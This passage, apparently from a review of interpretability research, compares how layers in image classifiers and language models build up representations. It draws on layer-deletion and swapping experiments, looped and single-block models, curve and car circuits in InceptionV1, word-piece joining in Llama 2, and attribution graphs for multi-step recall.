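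The start of the band is less certain than the end because, as the researchers point out, the noise could mean that the Jacobian lens fails in early layers. They also looked for the boundary without the lens, by blending the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and inserting the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the vector at that position shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This supports a real change at that depth, at least for country names.

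The end of the band roughly coincides with the start of the last stage in the scheme of Lad and colleagues, which supports treating the final layers separately. The other boundaries match less well. When the researchers compared the lens directions at different layers, they found one long middle block with no clear break at the halfway point, where prediction ensembling should begin, though they note that some models have smaller blocks within it. The lens directions also account for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, so the rest could change halfway through without affecting these measurements. The study is therefore better evidence for a distinct final stage than against a division in the middle.

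### Early predictions in image classifiers

In a ViT, the vectors have the same number of dimensions in every layer, so researchers can apply the classifier's output matrix to any layer and get a score for every label, as Vilas and colleagues did in 2023. In most CNNs, the middle layers have a different number of channels from the last, so the matrix can't be applied to them. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a new classifier for each layer in 2016. In 2021, Robert Baldock and colleagues avoided this training by using nearest neighbours. Their method gives an image the most common label among the training images with the most similar activations at that layer. It compares images only within a layer, so rotating the basis between layers doesn't affect the result.

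Baldock and colleagues used predictions from intermediate layers to define prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. Images that a network learned late in training tended to have greater prediction depth.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the comparison in a language model, Pythia 12B, which has 143 saved copies from different points in training. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded when in training the answer became fixed and at which layer it became fixed in the finished model. With the tuned lens, the correlation between the two was positive on all eleven reported tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them, so the choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about depth.

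Prediction depth is one of the few measures that means nearly the same thing in vision networks and language models. In both, examples that take longer to learn also need more layers. This fits the idea of depth as a number of computing steps. It doesn't show what the layers represent, because a blurred photo of a cup may need more layers than a sharp photo of a cathedral.

### When the output is a label and when it is a token

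Image classifiers seem to progress from edges to objects largely because of the output they have to produce. A label such as "beagle" is abstract, since it applies to beagles in any pose, size or light. Training therefore favours vectors in late layers that keep what beagles have in common and drop most of the rest. As a result, the vectors usually become more abstract with each layer towards the output.

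A language model takes in tokens and produces tokens, which may be word fragments such as "edly". In between, it may represent something more abstract, such as the answer to a sum. An autoregressive transformer gains little by keeping that representation until the last layer, because later positions can use a position's vector only from earlier layers. Anything the model needs for later words must therefore be available before the last layer.

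The final vector can still reflect complex information. It assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and if the next word is the name of the murderer in a detective novel, getting those probabilities right may depend on the whole plot. But the vector has to express all of this as probabilities over tokens, many of which are fragments of words, whereas a classifier can express what it has computed about an object as the object's name.

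If the output format explains the difference, image models that don't produce labels should behave differently from classifiers. The kitchen generator studied by Bau, Zhu and colleagues fits this prediction, since its object units were most common well before the layers that produce the pixels. But the generator starts from random numbers, so it can show only the return from objects to details. It has no counterpart to the earlier stage in which a language model builds up meaning from its input.

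MAE, the ViT trained to fill in missing parts of images, has to produce pixels, yet Dorszewski and colleagues found mostly objects, plants and animals in its late blocks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument, because those blocks are only MAE's encoder. A separate decoder, which researchers normally discard after training, turns the encoder's output into pixels, so the last labelled block isn't close to the real output. Any return to fine detail could happen in the decoder.

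DINOv2 learns to give similar vectors to different views of the same picture, so its output is neither a label nor an image. The argument from output format doesn't clearly imply that complexity should rise or fall towards such an output, so the uneven curve that Dorszewski and colleagues measured isn't evidence for or against the argument.

The argument explains the language-model results well, but its only direct support in vision so far comes from the kitchen generator. A fairer test needs an image network whose input and output are the same kind of thing, such as one that predicts the next patch of a picture from the patches before it.

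## Removing, reordering and reusing layers

A lens shows what a layer's output contains, but usually not whether the rest of the network depends on that layer. To test this, researchers remove a layer from a trained network, move it, or run another layer in its place, then measure how much the network's output changes. In image networks, the result depends heavily on whether the network has residual connections.

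### Deleting layers from a ResNet

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared two CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was a 15-layer version of VGG, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. The other was a residual network, or ResNet, with 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks and a residual connection around each block. The researchers deleted one VGG layer or one ResNet block at a time, without retraining.

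Deleting any layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a ResNet block usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the feature maps, where deletion lowered accuracy modestly. One VGG layer is about 7 per cent of its network and one ResNet block about 2 per cent, but that difference seems far too small to explain the gap in results.

Veit and colleagues explain this by counting routes. At each block, information can go through the block or skip it, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Three blocks, A, B and C, give eight routes: one that skips every block, and A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. Deleting B closes the four routes that include it and leaves the other four. VGG has no skips, so its only route goes through every layer, and deleting any layer breaks that route.

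The number of routes only partly explains why the network keeps working after losing half of them. The effect also depends on how much each route contributes to the output. As an invented example, suppose the input is 1 and each of the three blocks computes one tenth of what it receives. With residual connections, each block turns x into x + 0.1x, so the output is 1.1³ = 1.331. The route that skips every block contributes 1, the three single-block routes 0.1 each, the three two-block routes 0.01 each and the longest route 0.001. Deleting B reduces the output to 1.21, only 9 per cent lower. Without residual connections, the output is 0.001, and deleting B increases it tenfold to 0.01.

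Real blocks do more than multiply their input by a constant. When a block receives x + f(x), its output generally doesn't separate into one part from x and another from f(x), so a real network's output doesn't split neatly into one term per route. The route count therefore helps describe how the blocks are connected, but it isn't a count of independent computations.

Veit and colleagues call the behaviour ensemble-like because the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, much as a committee gets gradually worse when it loses members. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, the error was still only about 20 per cent, where guessing would give 90. (The paper puts the share of surviving routes at roughly one in a million, but 2⁴⁴ divided by 2⁵⁴ is about one in a thousand.)

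They also measured how much routes of different lengths contribute to training in a 110-layer ResNet. Most routes pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient, which determines how the weights change, weakened roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. Routes longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost no gradient. The network therefore seems to learn mainly through chains of dependent steps much shorter than its layer count suggests.

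### Refining features over several blocks

Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks in the trained ResNet. The error again rose smoothly with more swaps, and many of the new orders raised it only slightly. This is hard to reconcile with the view that each layer builds more complex features from those of the previous layer, because a detector for parts should fail if it runs before the detectors for edges.

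*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) offered a way to reconcile the two. A ResNet has a few groups of blocks. Feature maps stay the same size within a group, and between groups the network shrinks the maps and adds channels. Veit and colleagues could therefore only swap blocks within a group, where the sizes match. Greff and colleagues proposed that the first block of a group makes a rough estimate of each feature and later blocks refine it, so that features become more complex only from one group to the next.

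They stated the idea as a condition on averages. If aₖ is the value of a feature after block k and A is the value it is heading towards, then

average of (aₖ − A) = 0

for every block in the group. Individual estimates may be too high or too low, but they should be right on average, and the spread of the errors should shrink with each block. In a 50-layer ResNet run on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the average error was close to zero in three of the four groups, and the spread shrank as predicted. In the last group, the estimates were too low.

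The shrinking spread is weak evidence of refinement. Nobody can observe the true value A, so any such test needs a stand-in. If the stand-in is the group's own final output, the spread will tend to shrink whatever the blocks do, because fewer changes remain. The deletion results are better evidence. If blocks within a group refine the same features, deleting one should remove one round of refinement, while deleting a block between groups should disturb a change in the features themselves. Blocks between groups did matter more.

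Lad and colleagues trace a related idea, iterative inference, to Greff and colleagues and to *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017). On this view, each layer moves the vector in a direction that lowers the network's error. This claim is about progress towards the answer, so it could hold whether or not successive layers represent the same features.

Standard ViTs have no such built-in groups, because their vectors stay the same length throughout. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues removed several layers at a time from ViTs. Removing attention or MLP layers separately reduced accuracy less than removing whole blocks. They took this as a sign that the parts of a block are only loosely adapted to one another. Removing MLPs reduced accuracy less than removing the same number of attention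 layers. They always kept the first block, so we can't tell from these results whether ViTs are especially sensitive at the input.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested a milder change, dropping some of the values that enter a block. A large ViT tolerated the loss of up to 25 per cent of them, whereas ResNet-50 performed much worse when values were dropped in its early layers. The paper warns that the two architectures are too different for a direct comparison of the numbers to mean much. Dropping patch values in the ViTs' last layer had no effect, because the models predict the label from a separate vector. This may also explain why boundaries became harder to read in the last layers of Sanghavi's ViT.

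### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Lad and colleagues ran similar tests on four GPT-2 models, with 12 to 48 layers, and four Pythia models, with 24 or 32. The models ranged from 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested the models on one million tokens from the Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on. They deleted each layer in turn, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They compared the altered model's predictions with the original's using KL divergence, the share of top predictions that stayed the same, and the change in entropy.

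Models with layers deleted or moved kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. That range evidently applies to the middle layers, because deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic. Models damaged in this way spread their predictions over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in Pythia, but GPT-2 kept most of its predictions.

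In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Suppose the layers compute f and g. The normal order gives

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

and the swapped order gives

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)).

Swapping two adjacent layers keeps both additions and only slightly changes each layer's input. If f(x) and g(x) are small compared with x, the two orders will usually give similar results. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations can run in either order. However, the test only covers neighbouring layers. A layer may depend heavily on something computed ten layers earlier, and swapping it with the next layer wouldn't reveal that.

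Models with more layers were more robust, partly because each layer is a smaller share of the total (8 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 and 2 per cent in the largest). Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia because its layers have fewer weights and because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They didn't test either explanation.

### Why the ends are sensitive

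In the four-stage scheme, heavy damage from deleting early layers is a sign of detokenization, and renewed sensitivity to deletion at the end is a sign of residual sharpening. But deleting a layer can do damage both by removing what the layer computed and by giving the next layer input unlike any it received in training. Every layer of VGG is essential by this test, but that doesn't mean VGG has 15 distinct stages.

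Removing the first layer of a language model is especially likely to cause a mismatch. The second layer then receives raw token vectors, whereas in training it always received those vectors plus the first layer's output. Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the table of vectors that represent the model's input tokens. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP processes each token without information from its neighbours. Removing it could still disrupt every later layer.

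The deletion method makes this harder to settle. A layer might add the same large vector at every position, whatever the text. That vector carries no information about the input, but later layers have adapted to it, so removing it may severely damage the model's performance. Replacing a layer's output with its average over many texts would keep the constant part and remove the rest. Belrose and colleagues had proposed this, but Lad and colleagues used plain deletion so they could compare the results with those of their layer swaps.

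At the other end, the last layer must leave the vector in a format that the output matrix can use. Swapping the last two layers of Pythia puts a layer in the final position that was never trained to do this. The swap shows that the last layer's position matters, but not that the layer sharpens anything. Sensitivity to deletion therefore adds little to the evidence that word pieces, neurons and lenses provide for either stage.

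### How much late layers build on each other

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the dependence between layers more directly. Most of their detailed results come from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on ten maths word problems. They skipped one layer and recorded how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. If c is what a later layer normally adds and c′ is what it adds after the skip, the effect is

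‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. A layer that normally adds (3, 4) and now adds (3, 1) has changed by 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers kept the largest value over all tokens and problems, because some layers may matter only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' contributions a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the current prediction just as much. The late layers are therefore useful but mostly don't build on one another, so much of the second half could almost run in parallel.

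The researchers also skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Some decline in the effect with depth is unavoidable, because a vector can influence later positions only through attention in the remaining layers. But this alone would probably produce a gradual decline rather than a near-total loss of influence from the middle onwards.

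Other measurements changed at about the same depth. Layers' contributions became smaller relative to the residual stream, except in the last few layers. They also switched from mostly pointing against the stream's existing direction, which suggests erasing, to mostly pointing along it, which suggests strengthening. The logit lens predictions began to approach the model's final prediction. The shrinking is partly expected, because the stream grows as layers add to it, but growth alone doesn't explain the change of direction or the results of skipping layers. Together, the skipping results and these measurements are better evidence for a change halfway through than a logit lens curve alone, since skipping a layer doesn't require the output matrix to decode anything.

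### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model works through a problem one step per layer, problems with more steps should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score for maths problems of several difficulty levels and for questions that require several facts in sequence, using 20 examples for each level. The score is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affected later positions. It didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

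This can be true even though harder predictions settle at later layers in the lens results. A late layer may change which token ranks first without using the results of many earlier steps, so a prediction that settles late doesn't necessarily come from a longer calculation. That weakens the case for treating prediction depth as a count of computing steps.

The negative result is also limited because an average over all layers could hide a change in a few of them, and 20 examples per level could miss a small effect. In another test, the researchers replaced a token's vector with an uninformative average at one layer after another to find where it stopped mattering. For arithmetic, tokens from every step stopped mattering around the middle of the network. The researchers describe the results for two-step factual questions as less clear.

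Anthropic's later study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes an apparent exception, the silent sum in which the intermediate result, "nine", appeared some layers before the answer, "seven". This one example, from a different model, shows that later steps can occupy later layers, but not how often they do.

Csordás and colleagues also found exceptions: transformers with 244 million weights, trained from scratch on generated maths problems, used deeper layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when training didn't require the models to predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable, and stronger still in MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly didn't produce this effect. Stacking transformer layers therefore doesn't always lead to the fixed depth seen in Llama, and the training task seems to be part of the cause.

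To find out what additional layers contribute, Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vectors from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer a third of the way up one model matched a layer about a third of the way up the other. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

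The matching is consistent with that, but the larger model could still be doing new computation. If both models move gradually from the current token to a prediction of the next, layers at the same relative depth will resemble each other even if the larger model also computes things that the smaller one can't. The results of that extra computation would be in the part of the vectors that the linear map fails to predict.

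### Copying a ViT with fewer blocks

If neighbouring layers do similar work, one layer run repeatedly should be able to replace several of them. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) first compared the vectors at every pair of layers in a range of ViTs, and found that the layers fell into a few groups of consecutive layers with similar vectors. As with autoencoder features in language models, this similarity alone doesn't show that the layers compute similar things.

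The researchers therefore built copies of the 12-block DINOv2, which they call Raptor. Each copy has two, three or four different blocks, and each block runs several times in a row, for a total of 12 steps. They trained the copies to reproduce DINOv2's vectors after every layer, not just the last. A linear probe reached 84.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with DINOv2, 81.2 per cent with the two-block copy (96 per cent of DINOv2's accuracy) and 83.0 per cent with the three-block copy (98 per cent).

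The copies lost more on tasks that require an answer for each part of the picture. On a standard test of labelling image regions, the two-block copy kept 83 per cent of DINOv2's score and the three-block copy 91 per cent. A smaller version of DINOv2 beat both copies on this test, although the three-block copy beat it on ImageNet. Copying therefore seems to lose more spatial detail than information about which objects are present.

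Each block in the copies receives a learned vector that depends on which layer it is imitating, so it doesn't do exactly the same thing each time it runs. Adding these vectors improved one version of the three-block copy by 2.5 percentage points. In smaller experiments, Raptor reproduced the vectors of untrained ViTs better than those of trained ones. A ViT with random weights hasn't learned to reuse a computation, so some of Raptor's success must come from the architecture.

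The best evidence that the groups have different functions comes from another swapping experiment. DINOv2's accuracy changed little when a layer was replaced with one from the same group, but collapsed when the replacement came from a different group. The ViT's vectors stay the same size throughout, so the boundaries between groups are not forced by a change in vector size. The result is what we would expect if training had produced something like the groups that ResNets have by design.

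### Running a single block many times

In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained ViTs that have only one block. The base-sized model runs its block 12 times and has 8.6 million weights, compared with 86.6 million in an ordinary base-sized ViT. It reached 77.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, one percentage point below the ordinary ViT.

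Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, also ran one block 12 times, but found a much larger drop in accuracy. They then restored some variety with "experts", which are alternative versions of the block's MLP. At each step, their model blends the experts in proportions that depend only on the step's position in the network. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for base-sized models. The copies of DINOv2 were tested with linear probes.

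| Study and training | Ordinary 12-block ViT | One block, 12 times | Four blocks or four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byra and colleagues, from scratch | 78.9% | 77.9% | – |
| Bulat and colleagues, from scratch | 82.8% | 76.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulat and colleagues, copying DINOv2 | 84.5% | 79.4% | 83.5% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, copying DINOv2 | 84.5% | – | 83.2% |

The single-block models trained from scratch are only 1.5 points apart, so most of the disagreement comes from the ordinary ViTs, which differ by 3.9 points. Bulat and colleagues used a different training recipe, which improved the model with 12 separate blocks but not the single-block model. The loss that Byra and colleagues report may therefore be small partly because their ordinary ViT wasn't performing at its best.

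The width of the vectors matters too. With vectors half as long, the single-block model of Byra and colleagues scored 68.1 per cent, against 78.2 for the model with 12 different blocks. Two blocks that each ran six times reached 72.9 per cent, and six blocks that each ran twice reached 78.1. Narrow networks evidently need several different blocks, but fewer than 12.

A model that reuses a single block is also useful for studying depth. Its weights are the same at every step, so any difference between early and late steps must come from the changing vectors. Byra and colleagues generated images that activated three neurons in such a model at each step. The images showed simple repeating textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later ones. Three neurons are only an illustration, but they show that the same neuron can respond to more complex features at later steps, so the familiar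 progression from simple to complex doesn't require separate early and late detectors.

Attention pointed most accurately at the object around the middle of the run, then became less accurate while classification kept improving. The block also relies on different parts of its weights at different steps. When the researchers removed 60 per cent of the directions in one of the attention matrices, accuracy was about 54 per cent if they chose which directions to keep separately for each step, and about 23 per cent if they kept the same ones at every step.

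Bulat and colleagues' model also developed something like groups of layers. In a version trained only to match DINOv2's final vectors, the expert with the largest share changed just a few times over the 12 steps, and each expert had the largest share for one unbroken stretch. The training didn't specify where these stretches should begin or end. Assigning the experts to different stretches made the final vectors less like DINOv2's.

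### Language models that loop

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* covers four language models that run a series of different layers several times. It tracks changes in attention with a mixing score, which is 0 if each position attends to a single token and 1 if attention is spread evenly over all permitted tokens. In most of the models, the score rose and fell in the same pattern in every loop, and this pattern resembled the one across all the layers of an ordinary model.

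Ouro, which was trained with loops from the start, followed a pattern much like that of the Llama models in each loop. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained to run only once. A third model was an ordinary Llama until researchers made its middle layers loop. Separate layers at the beginning and end still handled the first and last stages, while the loop repeated the middle stages. Only Huginn-0125 had a pattern that didn't match any known ordinary model. The researchers attribute this to its rescaling of the residual stream at every layer.

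Ouro has no separate final layers, so the end of its loop has to produce a prediction. The accuracy of its logit lens predictions fell at the start of later loops and rose again by the end of each one, as the vectors moved away from the output format and back. Position within the loop is therefore a better guide to how close a looped model's state is to the output than the number of steps the model has taken.

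The stages can drift when a model runs for more loops than in training, as Ouro's did. In a small version of Parcae, the researchers multiplied the residual stream by a number ρ to control how much of it carried over from one loop to the next. With ρ at 0.25, the stages stayed the same for up to 128 loops, although the model had trained with at most 16. With ρ at 1, which carries everything over, the stream kept growing and the stages drifted.

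### What residual connections explain

If each layer adds only a modest amount to its input, residual connections can explain much of why image networks and language models both tolerate deleted or swapped layers, and why nearby layers are similar in both. This doesn't require the layers to have learned anything in particular, which is probably part of why Raptor could copy untrained ViTs so well. Robust middle layers are therefore weak evidence that language models have feature engineering and prediction ensembling stages, since ResNets have robust middle layers too.

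Every layer in DINOv2 and Llama 3.1 70B has the same kind of residual connection, so residual connections don't explain why DINOv2 collapses when a layer comes from the wrong group, or why the second half of Llama 3.1 70B has so little influence on later positions. These differences between layers must have other causes, including training and, for influence on later positions, the number of layers that follow.

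A network can progress from simple features to objects and still tolerate the deletion of a layer. The ResNet-50 units that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled followed the usual order of colours, textures and objects, even though ResNets can generally lose a block with little harm. Robustness to deletion instead undermines the idea that each layer is a necessary step towards the next. That idea fits older networks without residual connections, such as AlexNet and VGG. In this respect, a ViT or a ResNet is more like a language model than like VGG.

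## Tracing how later layers build on earlier ones

Deleting or swapping a layer shows how much a network depends on it, but not what later layers use from it. In a strict hierarchy, the network computes later features from earlier ones. Finding wheel units in one layer and car units in the next doesn't establish such a hierarchy, because the network could compute both separately from simpler patterns. To tell whether a car unit uses the wheel units, researchers have to examine the weights between them, or change the wheel units' activations and see whether the car unit's activation changes too. They have done this for only a few features in each kind of network.

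### Curves in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reasoned that once they knew what two connected units in InceptionV1 respond to, they should be able to interpret the weight between them. The earlier unit raises the later unit's activity if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. They call a set of features and the weights connecting them a circuit. Because the layers are convolutional, each connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grid therefore also shows at which positions the earlier feature raises or lowers the later unit's activity.

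Their simplest example is the curve units in layer 3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a more detailed study, covers ten of these units. Together they span all orientations, and they respond regardless of differences in brightness, texture and colour.

The curve units get most of their input from line units and simpler curve units. The connection from a simple curve unit with the same orientation as the later one is a 5×5 grid whose positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later unit therefore responds most when the simpler unit detects a suitable piece of curve at every point along an arc. Simple curve units with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

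An invented example with three positions on the arc shows why the negative weights help. At each position, the later unit has a weight of +1 for early unit A, which matches the curve, and −1 for early unit B, which responds to curves that bend the other way. Its constant is −2. A complete curve activates A three times, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1. An isolated piece activates A once, which gives 1 − 2 = −1, and the network replaces this with 0. A wavy line might activate A twice and B once, which gives 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, so the output is again 0. Without the negative weight for B, the wavy line would give 2 − 2 = 0, which is exactly at the unit's threshold.

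In InceptionV1, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve unit, which would be a strange coincidence if the weights had nothing to do with curves. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers built an artificial network by hand using the algorithm they had read from the weights. Its curve units responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations roughly as the originals did.

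The hand-built network shows that this algorithm is enough to produce similar curve units, but InceptionV1 may also use other inputs. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Their 5×5 grids also simplify the network, which often computes such a connection in two steps with a nonlinear function in between. To make the grids, they multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring that function.

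### Cars and dogs' heads

A unit in layer 4c responds to cars by combining the outputs of earlier units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. It responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom, so its response depends on where the parts are as well as whether they are present.

The longest circuit in *Zoom In* spans four layers and recognises dogs' heads. In three of those layers, InceptionV1 has separate units for heads that face left and heads that face right. The two sets inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them, and units in the last layer respond to heads facing either way. Some intermediate units respond to a head with a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side of the neck.

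Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have used a cruder method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. At least some of the dog units depend on how the parts are arranged, which is relevant to the dispute over whether object units respond to whole objects or to local texture. However, more direct connections also run from parts of the head to the last units, bypassing the left and right versions, and *Zoom In* doesn't measure how much each route contributes. The researchers had not yet tested their account of this circuit by editing its weights.

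The car circuit also shows that a feature doesn't need its own unit in every layer. Layer 4c has a car unit, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. This is superposition, which also occurs in language models' neurons for two-word phrases. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish the two. A researcher who labelled only single units would conclude that the car feature had disappeared.

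These three circuits are a small part of one network, and Olah and colleagues say they left most of it unexplored. They found similar curve units in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but call their evidence that the same circuits recur "anecdotal". Gorton later used sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 and found additional curve features that weren't apparent from single units, so circuits drawn between single units may leave out some inputs.

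### How a language model joins "po" and "or"

In language models, researchers have traced detokenization, the joining of word pieces into whole words, in the most detail. In 2024, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that, at the last piece of a split word, information about the earlier pieces fades in the early layers. Guy Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the whole word becomes readable at the same position in early to middle layers. They proposed that attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word. The two findings are consistent, but they don't identify which components join a word or what each contributes.

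Benzi Busigin and Yuval Pinter addressed this in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. To judge whether a model had joined a word correctly, they needed to know what the vector for the complete word looks like. They therefore used words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, and split them artificially. Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers, has a single token for "poor", but it can also receive the word as "po" and "or". Their score, canonicity, compares the vector x at the last piece with the vector y that the model computes for the whole word, both taken from layer 30:

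canonicity = x·y / (|x| |y|)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. "Po" + "or" scores 0.91, but "err" + "or" scores only 0.48. The model's most likely next token was the same for the split word as for the whole word in 78 per cent of the highest-scoring fifth of splits, compared with 24 per cent of the lowest-scoring fifth. After "show" + "n", for example, the model predicted "ights", apparently because it treated "n" as the start of "nights".

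Busigin and Pinter then made thousands of pairs, each with one successful split and one failed split. In one set, the two splits share their second piece, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The MLP at the second position then starts from the same token in both runs, so any difference must come from the first piece, through attention. In the other set, the splits share their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder", which succeeds, and "fo" + "od", which fails.

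To find the components responsible, they used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another.

1. Run the model on "po" + "or" and save what the attention in layer 1 adds at the second position. (Layers count from zero, so this is the second layer.)
2. Run the model on "err" + "or", but replace the attention output at the same place with the saved one.
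3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and measure how closely the vector at layer 30 matches the one for "poor".

The result is a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

The failed runs had an average similarity of about 0.43 to the other split's word, and the successful runs about 0.95. Patching the layer 1 attention closed 53 per cent of the gap, raising the similarity to about 0.71. No other single component had as large an effect in this set, and patching before layer 1 had no effect. In the "or" example, the model still receives "err" as the first piece, but the model's vector at "or" ends up closer to "poor".

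Attention always moves information between words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the test on pairs of ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". The same patch closed about 6 per cent of the gap for these phrases and 51 per cent for split words. Layer 1 attention therefore seems to matter much more for joining the pieces of a split word than for combining neighbouring words.

When the splits shared their first piece, patching the attention closed only 1 per cent of the gap, because its output was already almost the same in both runs. Patching the MLP in layer 1 closed 53 per cent. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first brings information from "po" to the position of "or", and that the MLP then combines it with the information already there.

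The evidence for the MLP's part is less clear, because its output in the "fo" + "lder" run may contain information about "lder" as well as about the joined word, and patching copies both. Deleting the MLP's output at the last piece is a better test. This lowered average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any layer, although deleting the MLP in layer 0 did similar damage. The MLP evidently helps, but the rest of the network can still do much of the joining without it.

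The attention output doesn't represent the whole word either. Most of its effect comes from three of the layer's attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. What they add points only very slightly towards the whole word's input vector, with an average cosine of 0.053.

### Longer words and other models

For longer words, Busigin and Pinter used pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They patched the whole vector at the last piece, one layer at a time, to see how early it held most of the information. In Llama 2 7B, the patch closed 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words.

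Some of the information travels through the pieces in between. Each intermediate position passes it on during two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. Disrupting all the intermediate positions at once lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 9 per cent in three-piece words and 21 per cent in five-piece words. This route is a chain of dependent steps, but most of the signal evidently reaches the last piece some other way, since attention can also draw on the first piece directly.

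The same two stages appeared in all twelve models but took different numbers of layers. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. BLOOM, which gives attention relative distances by a different method, needed 5 layers for two pieces but 17 for four.

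Comparing GPT-J with GPT-Neo partly controls for differences other than position encoding, because the two models have the same tokenizer and training text. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, closed 80 per cent of the gap by layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which learns absolute positions, took until layer 5. The two also differ in size, but the wider set of models shows no clear link between size and the number of layers needed. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with absolute positions need extra layers to first work out which token came just before, but they haven't tested this explanation.

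The method works only for words that also exist as a single token, because other words have no reference vector. It therefore leaves out most rare words and names, where joining the pieces probably matters most. Common words are also rarely split into pieces like "Po" + "or", so a model may process such splits differently from those that regularly occur in its input.

### From Dallas to Austin

Joining "poor" happens within a few early layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a longer chain in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to connect Dallas with Austin directly.

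To trace the steps, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features. Few of these are active at once, and many are easier to label than neurons. The researchers used the replacement to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features influence each other and the final token, and then grouped related features by hand. The replacement and the graph follow the method of *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper that applied it to an 18-layer model.

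In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals, and this group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't go through Texas, so the model appears to use both paths at once.

A graph of the replacement model may not match what happens in the original, so Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model can use the state to find the capital. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on that route, since the shortcut also supports "Austin".

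*ADAG* (2026) reports figures for a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Intervening on a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas" left the probability of "Austin" at 52.7 per cent, compared with 94 to 97 per cent for some less important groups. Intervening on a group associated with capital cities changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4 per cent, apparently because the model still completed the first step but not the second.

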